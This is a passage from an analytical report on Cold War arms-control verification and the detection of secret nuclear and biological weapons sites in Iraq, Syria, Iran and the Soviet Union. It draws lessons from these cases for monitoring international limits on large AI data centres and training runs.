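A further rule, Agreed Statement F, covered other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning an antenna. It limited a radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres to three million, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Photographs show a radar's antenna area but not its power, though for the largest radars the area was almost enough to establish that they exceeded the limit. *History and the Current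 Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) lists the transmitting antenna of the Soviet Daryal radar as 30 by 40 metres. With that area of 1,200 square metres, the radar would reach the limit at only 2,500 watts, far less than it needs to operate. But Statement F exempted radars that track objects in space, and a photograph does not show what a radar is used for.

### Non-interference and deliberate concealment

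Article XII of the ABM Treaty sets out the rules on national technical means, and the Interim Agreement has a nearly identical article:

- Each country uses its national technical means in a way that is consistent with international law.
- Neither country interferes with the other's national technical means when they operate in that way.
- Neither country uses "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by those means.

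Silverstein calls such clauses collateral constraints because they restrict actions that would prevent monitoring, rather than the weapons themselves. The second rule would forbid a country from blinding a satellite with a laser, for example. But it protects only lawful monitoring, so it would not have covered an American spy plane in Soviet airspace.

Article XII weakens the third rule by adding that neither country has to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could therefore continue to do so. The word "deliberate" also weakens the rule, because it requires a judgement about motive, and analysts cannot determine motive from an image.

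The same treaty wording in an AI agreement would protect the satellites but would not help them see much more than they already can. Companies normally keep computers indoors, and some also put chillers indoors and power cables underground. A government could do all of this and describe it as current practice.

The ABM Treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could discuss ambiguous situations and unintended interference. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under President Reagan, complained to the Los Angeles Times that the commission was designed to deal with ambiguities, but the problem was violations.

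### Encrypted missile tests

The dispute over SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, concerned telemetry, the radio signals that a missile transmits during a test flight to send its designers measurements such as acceleration and fuel use. Foreign antennas can also pick up these signals, and analysts can use them to calculate the missile's weight and how much it can carry.

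SALT II allowed each country one new type of land-based long-range missile but any number of modified old ones. A missile counted as new if certain measurements, including its length, launch weight and the weight it could carry, differed from the old model's by more than 5%. Photographs could help with length, but analysts needed telemetry for the weights.

The negotiators agreed that each country could encrypt its telemetry except when this would impede verification. The Soviet Union continued to encrypt much of it, despite what the Los Angeles Times called a "somewhat loose pledge". To prove a breach, the United States would have had to specify which signals it needed, which would have shown the Soviet Union what American antennas could receive. The two governments resolved the problem only in the START treaty of 1991, which banned most encryption of telemetry and required each side to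 share its recordings.

A ban on encryption would be much harder to apply to data centres than to missile tests, because a data centre may carry bank records and private messages that its operator has a duty to protect. A missile test involves few legitimate secrets apart from the missile.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large phased-array radar under construction at Abalakovo, near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It was more than 465 miles (750 kilometres) from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. If it was an early-warning radar, both its location and its direction violated the ABM Treaty.

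The CIA compared the building with the four other known radars of its type and judged that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier, in the first half of 1981. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) dates the start of construction to about 1979. According to Podvig's history, the Soviet government approved the plan in September 1979, which may explain the newspaper's earlier date. The CIA's date therefore seems more likely for the start of construction.

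The ten-storey radar building at Abalakovo had gone unnoticed for about two years. In its 1985 article, the Los Angeles Times blamed cloud and the long Arctic night, but this explanation is not very convincing. Abalakovo is at about 58 degrees north, the latitude of northern Scotland, and has about six hours of daylight even in midwinter. Cloud would not have hidden the building for two years either. Analysts may have paid less attention to the area because they had reason to expect such radars near the borders.

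Once they had found the radar, analysts could easily measure it, but the two governments argued about its purpose for six years.

| Suggested purpose | Who argued for it | Main argument | Lawful at that location? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects in space | Soviet government | Statement F allowed such radars anywhere | Yes |
| Early warning of missile attack | CIA | It matched known early-warning radars and closed a gap in their coverage | No |
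| Directing interceptor missiles | Some Pentagon officials and senators | It was powerful and close to Soviet missile bases | No |

The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reports that the Pentagon stressed that the new Siberian radar could be an early step towards a nationwide missile defence, while CIA officials said it could be used for early warning.

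The CIA's technical arguments were strong. A press report, *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, summarises a classified 1984 CIA study. The radar pointed in the wrong direction to track incoming American land-based missiles. It had one face, whereas other Soviet missile-defence radars had four, and nuclear explosions could disrupt the frequency it would use. The radar was not yet transmitting, so analysts had presumably inferred the frequency from others of the same type. Podvig's figures support the point about frequency. Daryal radars used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 metres, compared with about one centimetre for the radar that guided Moscow's missile defences.

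Twenty senators told Reagan in 1988 that building the radar so far inland had reduced warning time by at least six minutes, which suggested that it was meant to direct interceptors. But according to Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, a 1986 CIA paper had already correctly concluded that the Soviet Union chose the site because it was near transport and would save money. The government did not declassify that paper until 2000, so the public could not weigh it against the senators' theory before then.

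Analysts correctly identified the radar's purpose from outside, mainly by comparing it with radars they already understood. Even without knowing the exact purpose, they could show that the radar probably broke a rule, because two of its three possible purposes were unlawful. Moscow could claim the exception for space tracking, and photographs alone could not disprove that claim. Podvig adds that the radar would certainly also have done some space tracking.

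In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a commercial satellite photo that appeared to confirm the American claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). That September the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought members of Congress to the site, where the group took more than 1,000 photographs. In October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a one-year halt to construction, but the United States insisted on demolition.

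American officials then disagreed about how to respond, according to a National Security Council staff paper attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* of July 1988. Officials agreed that the ban on such radars was essential, because building one takes years and so construction gives the other side warning of a larger defence. But they were divided over whether to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the United States suspend the treaty. No agency had proposed suspending any of it.

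The United States refused to conclude new strategic arms treaties until the radar was gone. At the treaty review that summer, a Soviet official suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American delegation rejected the idea.

On 23 October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. He told parliament that the leadership had needed time to learn "the whole truth". Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo two years earlier about winning concessions in exchange for action on the radar. A Soviet official had acknowledged the violation in an internal paper in December 1986.

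Satellites found the radar before it could do any military harm, and it never operated. But the Soviet Union admitted the violation only after six years of American pressure and a change of leadership in Moscow.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Tests near that limit were easy to detect and to distinguish from earthquakes, but their size was hard to measure.

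Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, or energy, from the magnitude of the waves it produces:

- Magnitude = *a* + 0.8 × log<sub>10</sub>(yield in kilotons)

The constant *a* depends on the rock, and 0.8 is approximate. Because the formula is logarithmic, an error of only 0.24 in magnitude doubles or halves the estimated yield.

American officials put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, so a test they estimated at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. The table shows how often an estimate would exceed the limit, assuming that a factor of two covers 95% of errors and that overestimates are as common as underestimates. The last column uses a factor of 1.3, roughly the accuracy American officials claimed for measurements made beside the explosion.

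| True yield | Lawful? | Chance that the estimate exceeds 150 kilotons, factor of 2 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 kilotons | Yes | 2.5% | Almost 0% |
| 100 kilotons | Yes | 13% | 0.1% |
| 120 kilotons | Yes | 26% | 5% |
| 150 kilotons | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| 200 kilotons | No | 79% | 98% |
| 300 kilotons | No | 97.5% | Almost 100% |

If the errors were independent, a country that carried out ten tests of 120 kilotons would have a 95% chance of at least one being estimated above the limit. Its rival could then wrongly accuse it of cheating. The rival could wait for an estimate above 300 kilotons before making an accusation, but then a country testing at 300 kilotons, twice the limit, would avoid being accused half the time.

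From 1984 the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably violated the 150-kiloton limit. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. It looked at the whole series of tests instead of the highest estimates, which was the better way to judge because lawful tests near the limit should produce some estimates above it.

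### Geology and the measurements of 1988

Analyzing more tests reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. American seismologists had based their formula largely on tests in Nevada, where they knew the yields. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves. The main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on older, colder rock that transmits the waves better. An explosion of the same yield therefore registers a higher magnitude there than in Nevada.

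If the difference is 0.3 magnitude units and an analyst ignores it, every Soviet yield will look 2.4 times its true size. A lawful test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 360 kilotons. The American government applied a correction, but many seismologists thought it was too small. The CIA changed its method in 1986, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields.

Better data had to come from Soviet territory, and in July 1986 a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began setting up a seismic station near Semipalatinsk. To satisfy the Soviet military, the group agreed to switch off its instruments if Soviet testing resumed, according to Hoffman. The station could therefore measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, but not record a Soviet nuclear test.

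In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions, first in Nevada in August and then at Semipalatinsk in September. The American method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable from the bottom up. Equipment on the surface sent pulses down the cable to measure how much was left, and technicians calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened.

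These measurements were unaffected by the deep rock that alters seismic waves on their way to distant stations. They also gave seismologists a Soviet explosion with a well-measured yield. Seismologists could compare that yield with the explosion's magnitude at distant stations to improve their value of *a*. One explosion could not account for every variation within the test site, but using it was much better than assuming that the rock under Kazakhstan resembled the rock under Nevada.

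In 1990 the two governments agreed on a protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons, and the treaty finally came into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so nobody used the new rules to check a Soviet explosion.

### After New START

Later missile treaties combined satellites with declarations and inspections. Baker identifies the verification systems of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, START and New START as the strongest of these, and finds no known major failure in them. That record is encouraging, but it can't include violations that nobody discovered.

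New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. American satellites can still count Russian silos, but the treaty's bans on interfering with satellites and concealing weapons from them have lapsed. The ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew from it, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

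### From missiles to data centres

Like silos and radars, large AI data centres are easier to detect because they are big and take many months to build. The CIA expected the Krasnoyarsk radar to take about five years to look complete from outside, so satellites found it years before then. A large data centre may take only 18 months. If analysts needed two years to notice it, as they did with the radar, they would find it after it had opened. Satellites now photograph the ground much more often, but analysts still have to recognise what they see.

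Measuring a quantity close to a limit poses almost the same problem for AI facilities as it did for nuclear tests. At the 95% confidence level used for those tests, the error Epoch AI expects in its power estimates corresponds to a factor of about 1.7, which is somewhat smaller than the error of the distant seismographs and larger than that of the cable.

A wrong assumption about chips would have the same effect as the error over rock. If analysts assumed that a country's data centres used newer chips than they did, they would overestimate the computing capacity of every site, and examining more sites remotely would not correct the mistake. As at Semipalatinsk, a visit to one site could improve the estimates for others if they used similar equipment.

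Missile silos have no civilian use, so a photograph of one is evidence of a weapon, whereas most data centres are lawful businesses. Silverstein warns that even a very thorough inspection can miss a violation when the restricted items also have legitimate uses, as in the chemical industry. Cruise missiles may be the closest parallel among Cold War missiles. The Los Angeles Times noted in 1985 that satellites could not distinguish a conventional anti-ship missile with a range of 300 miles from a nuclear one with a range of 3,000.

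AI training also sends out nothing like the shock wave of a nuclear explosion or the telemetry of a missile test for distant sensors to pick up, though it may cause power swings on the local grid. Seismographs thousands of kilometres away recorded the time and place of every Soviet nuclear test near 150 kilotons, even when analysts disagreed about its size. Analysts monitoring a limit on training runs, by contrast, could miss a run entirely.

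## Secret nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Foreign governments first had to establish whether Iraq, Syria and Iran had secret nuclear programmes, whereas Cold War analysts knew that the Soviet Union had missiles and tested nuclear weapons, and argued about their number and size. American intelligence agencies missed or misread several real sites for years, and in 2002 they described Iraqi weapons programmes that did not exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, was at first little help in finding secret ones because its inspectors checked only material that governments had declared.

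### Iraq's electromagnetic plant

A nuclear bomb requires either plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium with a much higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium has. Enrichment plants usually raise that share with centrifuges, which are fast-spinning tubes. Iraq relied mainly on an older method from the American wartime bomb project, in which large magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The slightly lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector.

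Iraqi scientists took up this method in 1982, the year after Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad. By late 1987 Iraq had begun building a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of the capital, according to *Nuclear*, a report by the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion. The plant looked complete from outside by January 1991. Two months earlier, American agencies had judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into American intelligence on Iraq, records that judgement.

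During the Gulf War of early 1991, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. According to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who later worked in Iraq, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the site's largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. This convinced commanders that the site was important, and they destroyed it in large air raids, still without knowing what it was for.

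The ceasefire required Iraq to admit United Nations inspectors. The first team visited Tarmiya in May 1991 and ruled out centrifuges and missiles. The main building, 80 by 120 metres, stood between two smaller ones that held 132 one-megawatt transformers, and the site had its own 175 MW substation. During the team's visit, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic project, which explained why the plant needed so much power.

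Inspectors then tried to find the missing equipment. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at a military compound near Falluja. Guards refused to let them in, but from a water tower they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Iraqi security men shot at team members as they drove around the compound and photographed the convoy, which was carrying parts of the magnets. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in a revised declaration of 7 July, according to an IAEA report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

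Davis and Kay call the failure to consider electromagnetic separation a major intelligence error, shared by governments, the IAEA and independent experts. Most specialists thought the method was obsolete, but the Iraqis had improved it with modern computer controls. Export controls did not cover its components. Iraq ordered the iron cores from European foundries in a crude form that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them in its own workshops. exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement* describes this careful purchasing as critical to keeping the programme secret. The plant had no air defences or rows of fences, and inspectors learned only later that the whole surrounding area was closed to civilians.

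In *Iraq's calutrons*, the physicist Gsponer (2001) says he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use this method. But he did not write his report until 1995, so his account is weak evidence that governments had a warning they could have acted on.

The programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, yet Davis and Kay mention no informant who revealed the electromagnetic project before the engineer fled. If each of these 27,000 people had even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of telling a foreign government, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would have been 93%. Most of them probably did not know what they were building, and those who did had good reason to fear Saddam Hussein's security services.

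It is uncertain how close Iraq was to a bomb. The inspectors Davis and Kay estimated that it was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. But when the war began, only eight of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya were running, none at its intended performance, and the two inspectors did not know whether Iraq could have made all 70 work.

### The centrifuge sites that bombers missed

Iraq also had a smaller centrifuge programme. In August 1987 the group running it moved from Iraq's main nuclear research centre to Rashdiya, a district of Baghdad. The Iraq Survey Group reports that the allies neither found nor bombed this site during the 1991 war. They also did not bomb Al Furat, where Iraq planned to produce and operate centrifuges. A Pentagon spokesman said analysts had taken Al Furat for "a general industrial facility", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

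The allies had therefore looked for centrifuges in the wrong place. According to an IAEA article, one of the inspectors' first aims in 1991 was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme, about which governments had given them a little information. Iraq admitted to having one but described it as a small research effort at the main centre. It hid Rashdiya's role until after Hussein Kamil, the head of its weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. By then inspectors had worked in the country for four years, with a legal right to enter any building.

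### Weapons that Iraq did not have

The discoveries of 1991 made American analysts much less willing to believe that Iraq had nothing to hide. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for policymakers, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to produce them, and had resumed making chemical weapons, of which it might hold up to 500 tonnes. These conclusions were all wrong. The Iraq Survey Group found that in 1991 Saddam had ended the nuclear programme and Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. The WMD Commission told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, as the Arms Control Association reports.

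The claim that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons rested mainly on satellite images. From March 2002 analysts saw trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots. At about 11 sites they noticed suspicious details, especially distinctive "Samarra-type" tanker trucks, which had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s. They inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, then that it was moving many of them, and finally that it must have started producing them again. After the war, investigators thoroughly searched the two most suspicious sites and found no chemical weapons. They also found plausible innocent explanations for the traffic.

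The increase in traffic may not even have been real. In its findings on chemical weapons, reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*, the Commission criticised analysts for failing to understand the limits of the images. Satellites had begun photographing the depots more often, so analysts would have seen more trucks even if Iraq had changed nothing. Suppose tankers visit a depot on one day in ten. On average, a satellite will record one visit every two months if it photographs the depot on five days a month, and two visits a month if it photographs it on 20. An analyst who counts sightings without counting photographs will think activity has quadrupled.

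The evidence on biological weapons came almost entirely from an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the CIA do so. Some CIA officers suspected that he was inventing his story, but the Commission found no evidence that their doubts reached Secretary of State Colin Powell. Powell relied on Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003. The CIA interviewed Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain why satellite images of one site showed a six-foot-high wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories had taken. He had also been abroad during a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed.

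A second informant seemed to confirm Curveball's story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that the second informant was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his reports, and analysts kept using them. According to one CIA analyst, the mistaken belief in mobile biological laboratories also made analysts more certain about chemical weapons. The analyst told the Commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence".

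The nuclear case depended mainly on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, but they had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts dismissed this as a cover story. The Commission concluded that the analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved", because they counted both confirming and contradictory facts as evidence for it.

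That reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability. If finding evidence of a programme makes the programme more likely, then searching and finding nothing must make it less likely, however slightly. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance of a secret programme and that a search never finds one that isn't there. If the state hides things so well that the search would miss a real programme 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing should change their estimate as follows:

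- Chance that there is a programme and the search misses it = 50% × 90% = 45%
- Chance that there is no programme = 50%
- Chance of a programme after the search = 45 ÷ (45 + 50) ≈ 47%

If a better search would miss a real programme only 40% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimated probability of a programme to 29%. Analysts who believed Iraq was good at concealment had reason to change their minds slowly, but never to become more confident that a programme existed each time they found nothing.

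A Senate committee reached similar conclusions in 2004. OnTheIssues' *Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq* (2004) reproduces its findings that most of the key judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it, and that "group think" led the agencies to presume that Iraq had active programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* adds that the agencies treated ambiguous intercepts and photographs as compelling evidence.

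Defenders of the agencies replied that Saddam had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors before and repeatedly obstructed them, and that other countries' intelligence services had made the same mistake. The Commission agreed that the suspicion was reasonable, but blamed the agencies for turning it into a presumption and failing to say how little evidence they had. It also noted that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to end the programmes. So even an honest, well-placed informant might have reported that Iraq still had the weapons.

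Some people read the evidence correctly. Specialists at the State Department and the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. So did Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, who reported in March 2003 that there was no evidence of any other use. His inspectors had returned to Iraq the previous November and could examine factories and question engineers, but they could not prove that Iraq had no secret programme. The IAEA had cautioned in 1998 that some uncertainty was inevitable when searching a whole country for things that are easy to hide.

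### The reactor at Al Kibar

Syria began building a reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), unnamed American officials explained how they had identified it. They first noticed who was meeting whom, and by 2003 they judged from this that contacts between North Korea and Syria were probably nuclear-related, but they did not know of any site. In 2005 they received indications that the two countries had a project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria.

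Analysts then searched satellite images of that region and found a large building near Al Kibar. Its exterior was already complete, and they could not tell its purpose. It had no visible power supply, ventilation or cooling system large enough for a reactor. The only good older images they found also showed the finished exterior.

Earlier pictures of the Syrian building might have revealed much more, because its original outline resembled that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The Syrians later added thin outer walls and a light roof that changed its shape.

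In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken with handheld cameras inside and outside the building. They showed the steel lining of the reactor vessel and vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, arranged like those at Yongbyon. Gjelten (2008) writes that a spy inside the site reportedly took the photographs, but the officials said only that the United States had "acquired" them.

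Analysts checked the photographs against satellite images by matching the doors, windows and holes in the walls. They also traced a ventilation duct from an interior picture to a window visible from above. This confirmed that the photographs showed the right building. The same kind of comparison exposed problems in Curveball's story, but the CIA confronted him with them only after the war.

The officials also stated their confidence more carefully than the agencies had in 2002. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and, at the time of the Israeli strike, medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They believed that Syria wanted plutonium for weapons, since the reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. But they had only low confidence in this conclusion, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel and no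 work on a weapon.

The pipeline and pump house that would supply Syria's reactor with river water for cooling first looked complete in early August 2007. Officials expected no further outward sign before the reactor started up. Israel bombed it on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

Independent analysts could not identify the building from commercial images and for seven months called it the "Box on the Euphrates". *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, expressed relief at the news of the interior photographs because there was finally some evidence. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, maintained that the building was a military site under construction, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

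Syria demolished the ruins and put a new building on top. When it let IAEA inspectors visit in June 2008, their samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli bombs, which the IAEA thought unlikely. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran later told the IAEA that in 2001 it had begun building two enrichment plants at Natanz, in the centre of the country. An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington in August 2002 and described it as a place for making nuclear fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published commercial satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the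 IAEA, visited in February 2003 and saw more than 100 centrifuges in the smaller plant. The larger, underground plant had room for about 50,000.

American intelligence agencies may already have been watching the site and kept quiet to protect their sources, so the public dates may not show when it was first detected.

Iran also had a legal argument for its silence. Under the safeguards rules it had originally accepted, it had to give the IAEA design details of a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Under the newer rules it accepted in 2003, it had to report a plant as soon as it decided to build one. An agreement on data centres would also need to set when states must declare a site. If they only had to do so when it opened, a satellite image of an undeclared data centre under construction would not show a violation.

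Iran's second enrichment site, Fordow, is in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in a short letter on 21 September 2009. Four days later President Obama, with the leaders of Britain and France, announced that Iran had been building it in secret. American officials said they had followed the site for several years and had become confident only in early 2009 that it was for enrichment. They did not reveal what evidence had persuaded them.

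Iran said that it began building the Fordow enrichment plant in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA found construction at the site in commercial satellite images from 2002 to 2004, and again from 2006 onwards. Both could be true if the Iranian military originally dug the tunnels for something else. The images alone could not establish when the site became nuclear.

Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. American officials argued that this was too few to fuel a nuclear power station but enough to produce material for a bomb, so the size of the plant was evidence of its purpose. The number of chips in a data centre does not indicate its purpose in the same way.

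### How long identification took

The table gives the time from the start of work at each site to the first known date when outsiders correctly identified its purpose. These lags are approximate because most of the start dates are.

| Site | Start of work | What observers knew before identification | Purpose identified | Main source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | Late 1987 | Suspected centrifuge or missile plant, early 1991 | May to July 1991 | Defector and inspectors | 3½ years |
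| Rashdiya, Iraq | August 1987, when the centrifuge group moved in | Iraq had some kind of centrifuge programme | August 1995 | Iraqi admission after a defection | 8 years |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Unidentified building, 2005 or 2006 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside | 6 years |
| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | Not public | August to December 2002 | Exile group, then satellite images | 1 to 2 years |
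| Fordow, Iran | 2006, or 2007 according to Iran | Tunnels under observation for several years | Early 2009 | Not disclosed | 1 to 3 years |

The median time from the start of construction to identification of these sites is three and a half years. A company can build a large data centre in 18 months. A state that built one as quickly and hid it for the median time could use it for two years before anyone identified it, which is enough time for seven training runs of 100 days each.

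More frequent satellite images help analysts notice a building sooner, but not necessarily understand it. At Al Kibar, analysts needed one to two years after finding the building to learn what it was, and at Fordow they apparently watched the tunnels for even longer. In at least three of the five cases, the decisive information came from a person who had been inside or a photograph taken there, and satellite images helped investigators check it.

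### Sites that nobody found

The table omits sites that closed before anyone identified them and sites that are still secret, so it understates how long a site can stay hidden. Baker notes that safeguards designed for declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every weapons programme he knows of in those cases was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

A simple model shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that states build many secret sites in the same year, that the sites stay hidden for ten years on average, and that the chance of discovery is the same at every moment. Researchers who look back after eight years will know of only 55% of the sites. Those sites will have taken an average of about three and a half years to discover, which is close to the median in the table. Researchers who took this figure as typical would think that sites stay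 hidden for about a third as long as they really do.

Luck also shortened some of the lags. Inspectors reached Tarmiya because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to let them in. Without the war, Iraq might have kept the plant secret until it had enriched enough uranium for a bomb. Rashdiya stayed hidden for eight years even with inspectors in the country, and might have stayed hidden longer if Kamil had not fallen out with his father-in-law, Saddam.

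The table also leaves out false alarms, which have no construction date from which to measure a lag. One false alarm, the claim in 2002 that Iraq had active weapons programmes, contributed to a war.

### Uranium and computer chips

Secret nuclear work needs some items that few lawful businesses buy. Iraq's centrifuge programme used machines for shaping thin metal tubes and a special steel for the spinning parts, both under export control. Iraq got them from Western suppliers anyway, but the purchases left records that inspectors later used to reconstruct the programme. AI chips are specialised too, but millions are in lawful use, so a large order is much weaker evidence of a secret project.

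Nuclear work also leaves particles. IAEA inspectors collect them by wiping surfaces with cloth, and laboratories can measure from the samples how far the uranium has been enriched, as the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) explains. In response to what Iraq had hidden, the agency added this method in the 1990s and in 1997 introduced an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

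In 2003, samples from the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran contained enriched uranium, even though Iran had extensively renovated the workshop before inspectors could take them. Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. But enriched uranium detected at a site was not necessarily produced there. The IAEA found that most of the highly enriched uranium at Natanz had probably arrived on second-hand equipment from Pakistan, although it had first looked like proof that Iran had been making weapons-grade material.

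A training run leaves no such residue. The 29,000 chips in the first section's example would fill about 3,600 eight-chip servers. At roughly 130 kilograms each, they would weigh about 470 tonnes in total and fill about two dozen trucks, compared with the 100 trucks at Falluja. Once the servers were gone, inspectors would find power cables and cooling pipes in the hall, but no trace on the walls or floor of what the machines had computed.

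Large data centres use a lot of power, which does make them harder to hide. Fordow could run on a few megawatts, and the reactor at Al Kibar had no power lines. Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment plant at Tarmiya was the exception. Its substation could supply about 175 megawatts, enough for 125,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, and was connected to the grid by an underground cable. Analysts who looked at the plant before and during the war did not work out its purpose from its power supply, but inspectors recognised the significance of the transformers when they saw them up close.

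At Al Kibar, analysts could also rule out other explanations. An oil-fired power station would have had fuel tanks and turbines, and an irrigation works would have had pipes leading away from the site. A reactor was one of the few remaining explanations for a site that needed so much river water in a remote desert. If analysts used the same process on a building with chillers, generators and a substation, they would usually conclude that it was an ordinary commercial data centre. A secret data centre could pass for lawful industry, as Al Furat did in 1991, even after analysts had found it, photographed it and correctly described everything they could see.

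## The Soviet biological weapons programme

While Iraq disguised individual plants, the Soviet Union disguised most of its biological weapons programme by spreading it across institutes and factories that appeared to do civilian biology, and some of their work really was civilian. American analysts had long suspected some of the military sites, but Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the director of one institute defected in 1989.

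The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It allows work on the same germs for medicine and defence, so whether a laboratory is lawful can depend on how its staff intend to use the results. The convention gives no country the right to inspect another's laboratories.

### Fifty sites with civilian explanations

The Soviet government decided to expand its programme at about the time it was negotiating the ban. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret order of 1971 that gave military biotechnology high priority and created an organisation called Biopreparat. A second order, in 1974, covered biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry, so any new institute could claim to belong to a national plan for better drugs and crops.

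According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), Biopreparat had 52 sites and employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 people at Ministry of Defence sites. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any Biopreparat site. Some of the 52 were workshops, garages or cover operations. The average was about 1,000 people per site, which is unremarkable for a research institute or a factory.

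*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the standard history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, also gives a total of 65,000 people, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Zilinskas explains that the official documents are still classified and that outsiders rely on people who worked in Biopreparat. The two totals may therefore share the same sources, so their agreement is limited evidence that the figure is correct.

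### What the images could show

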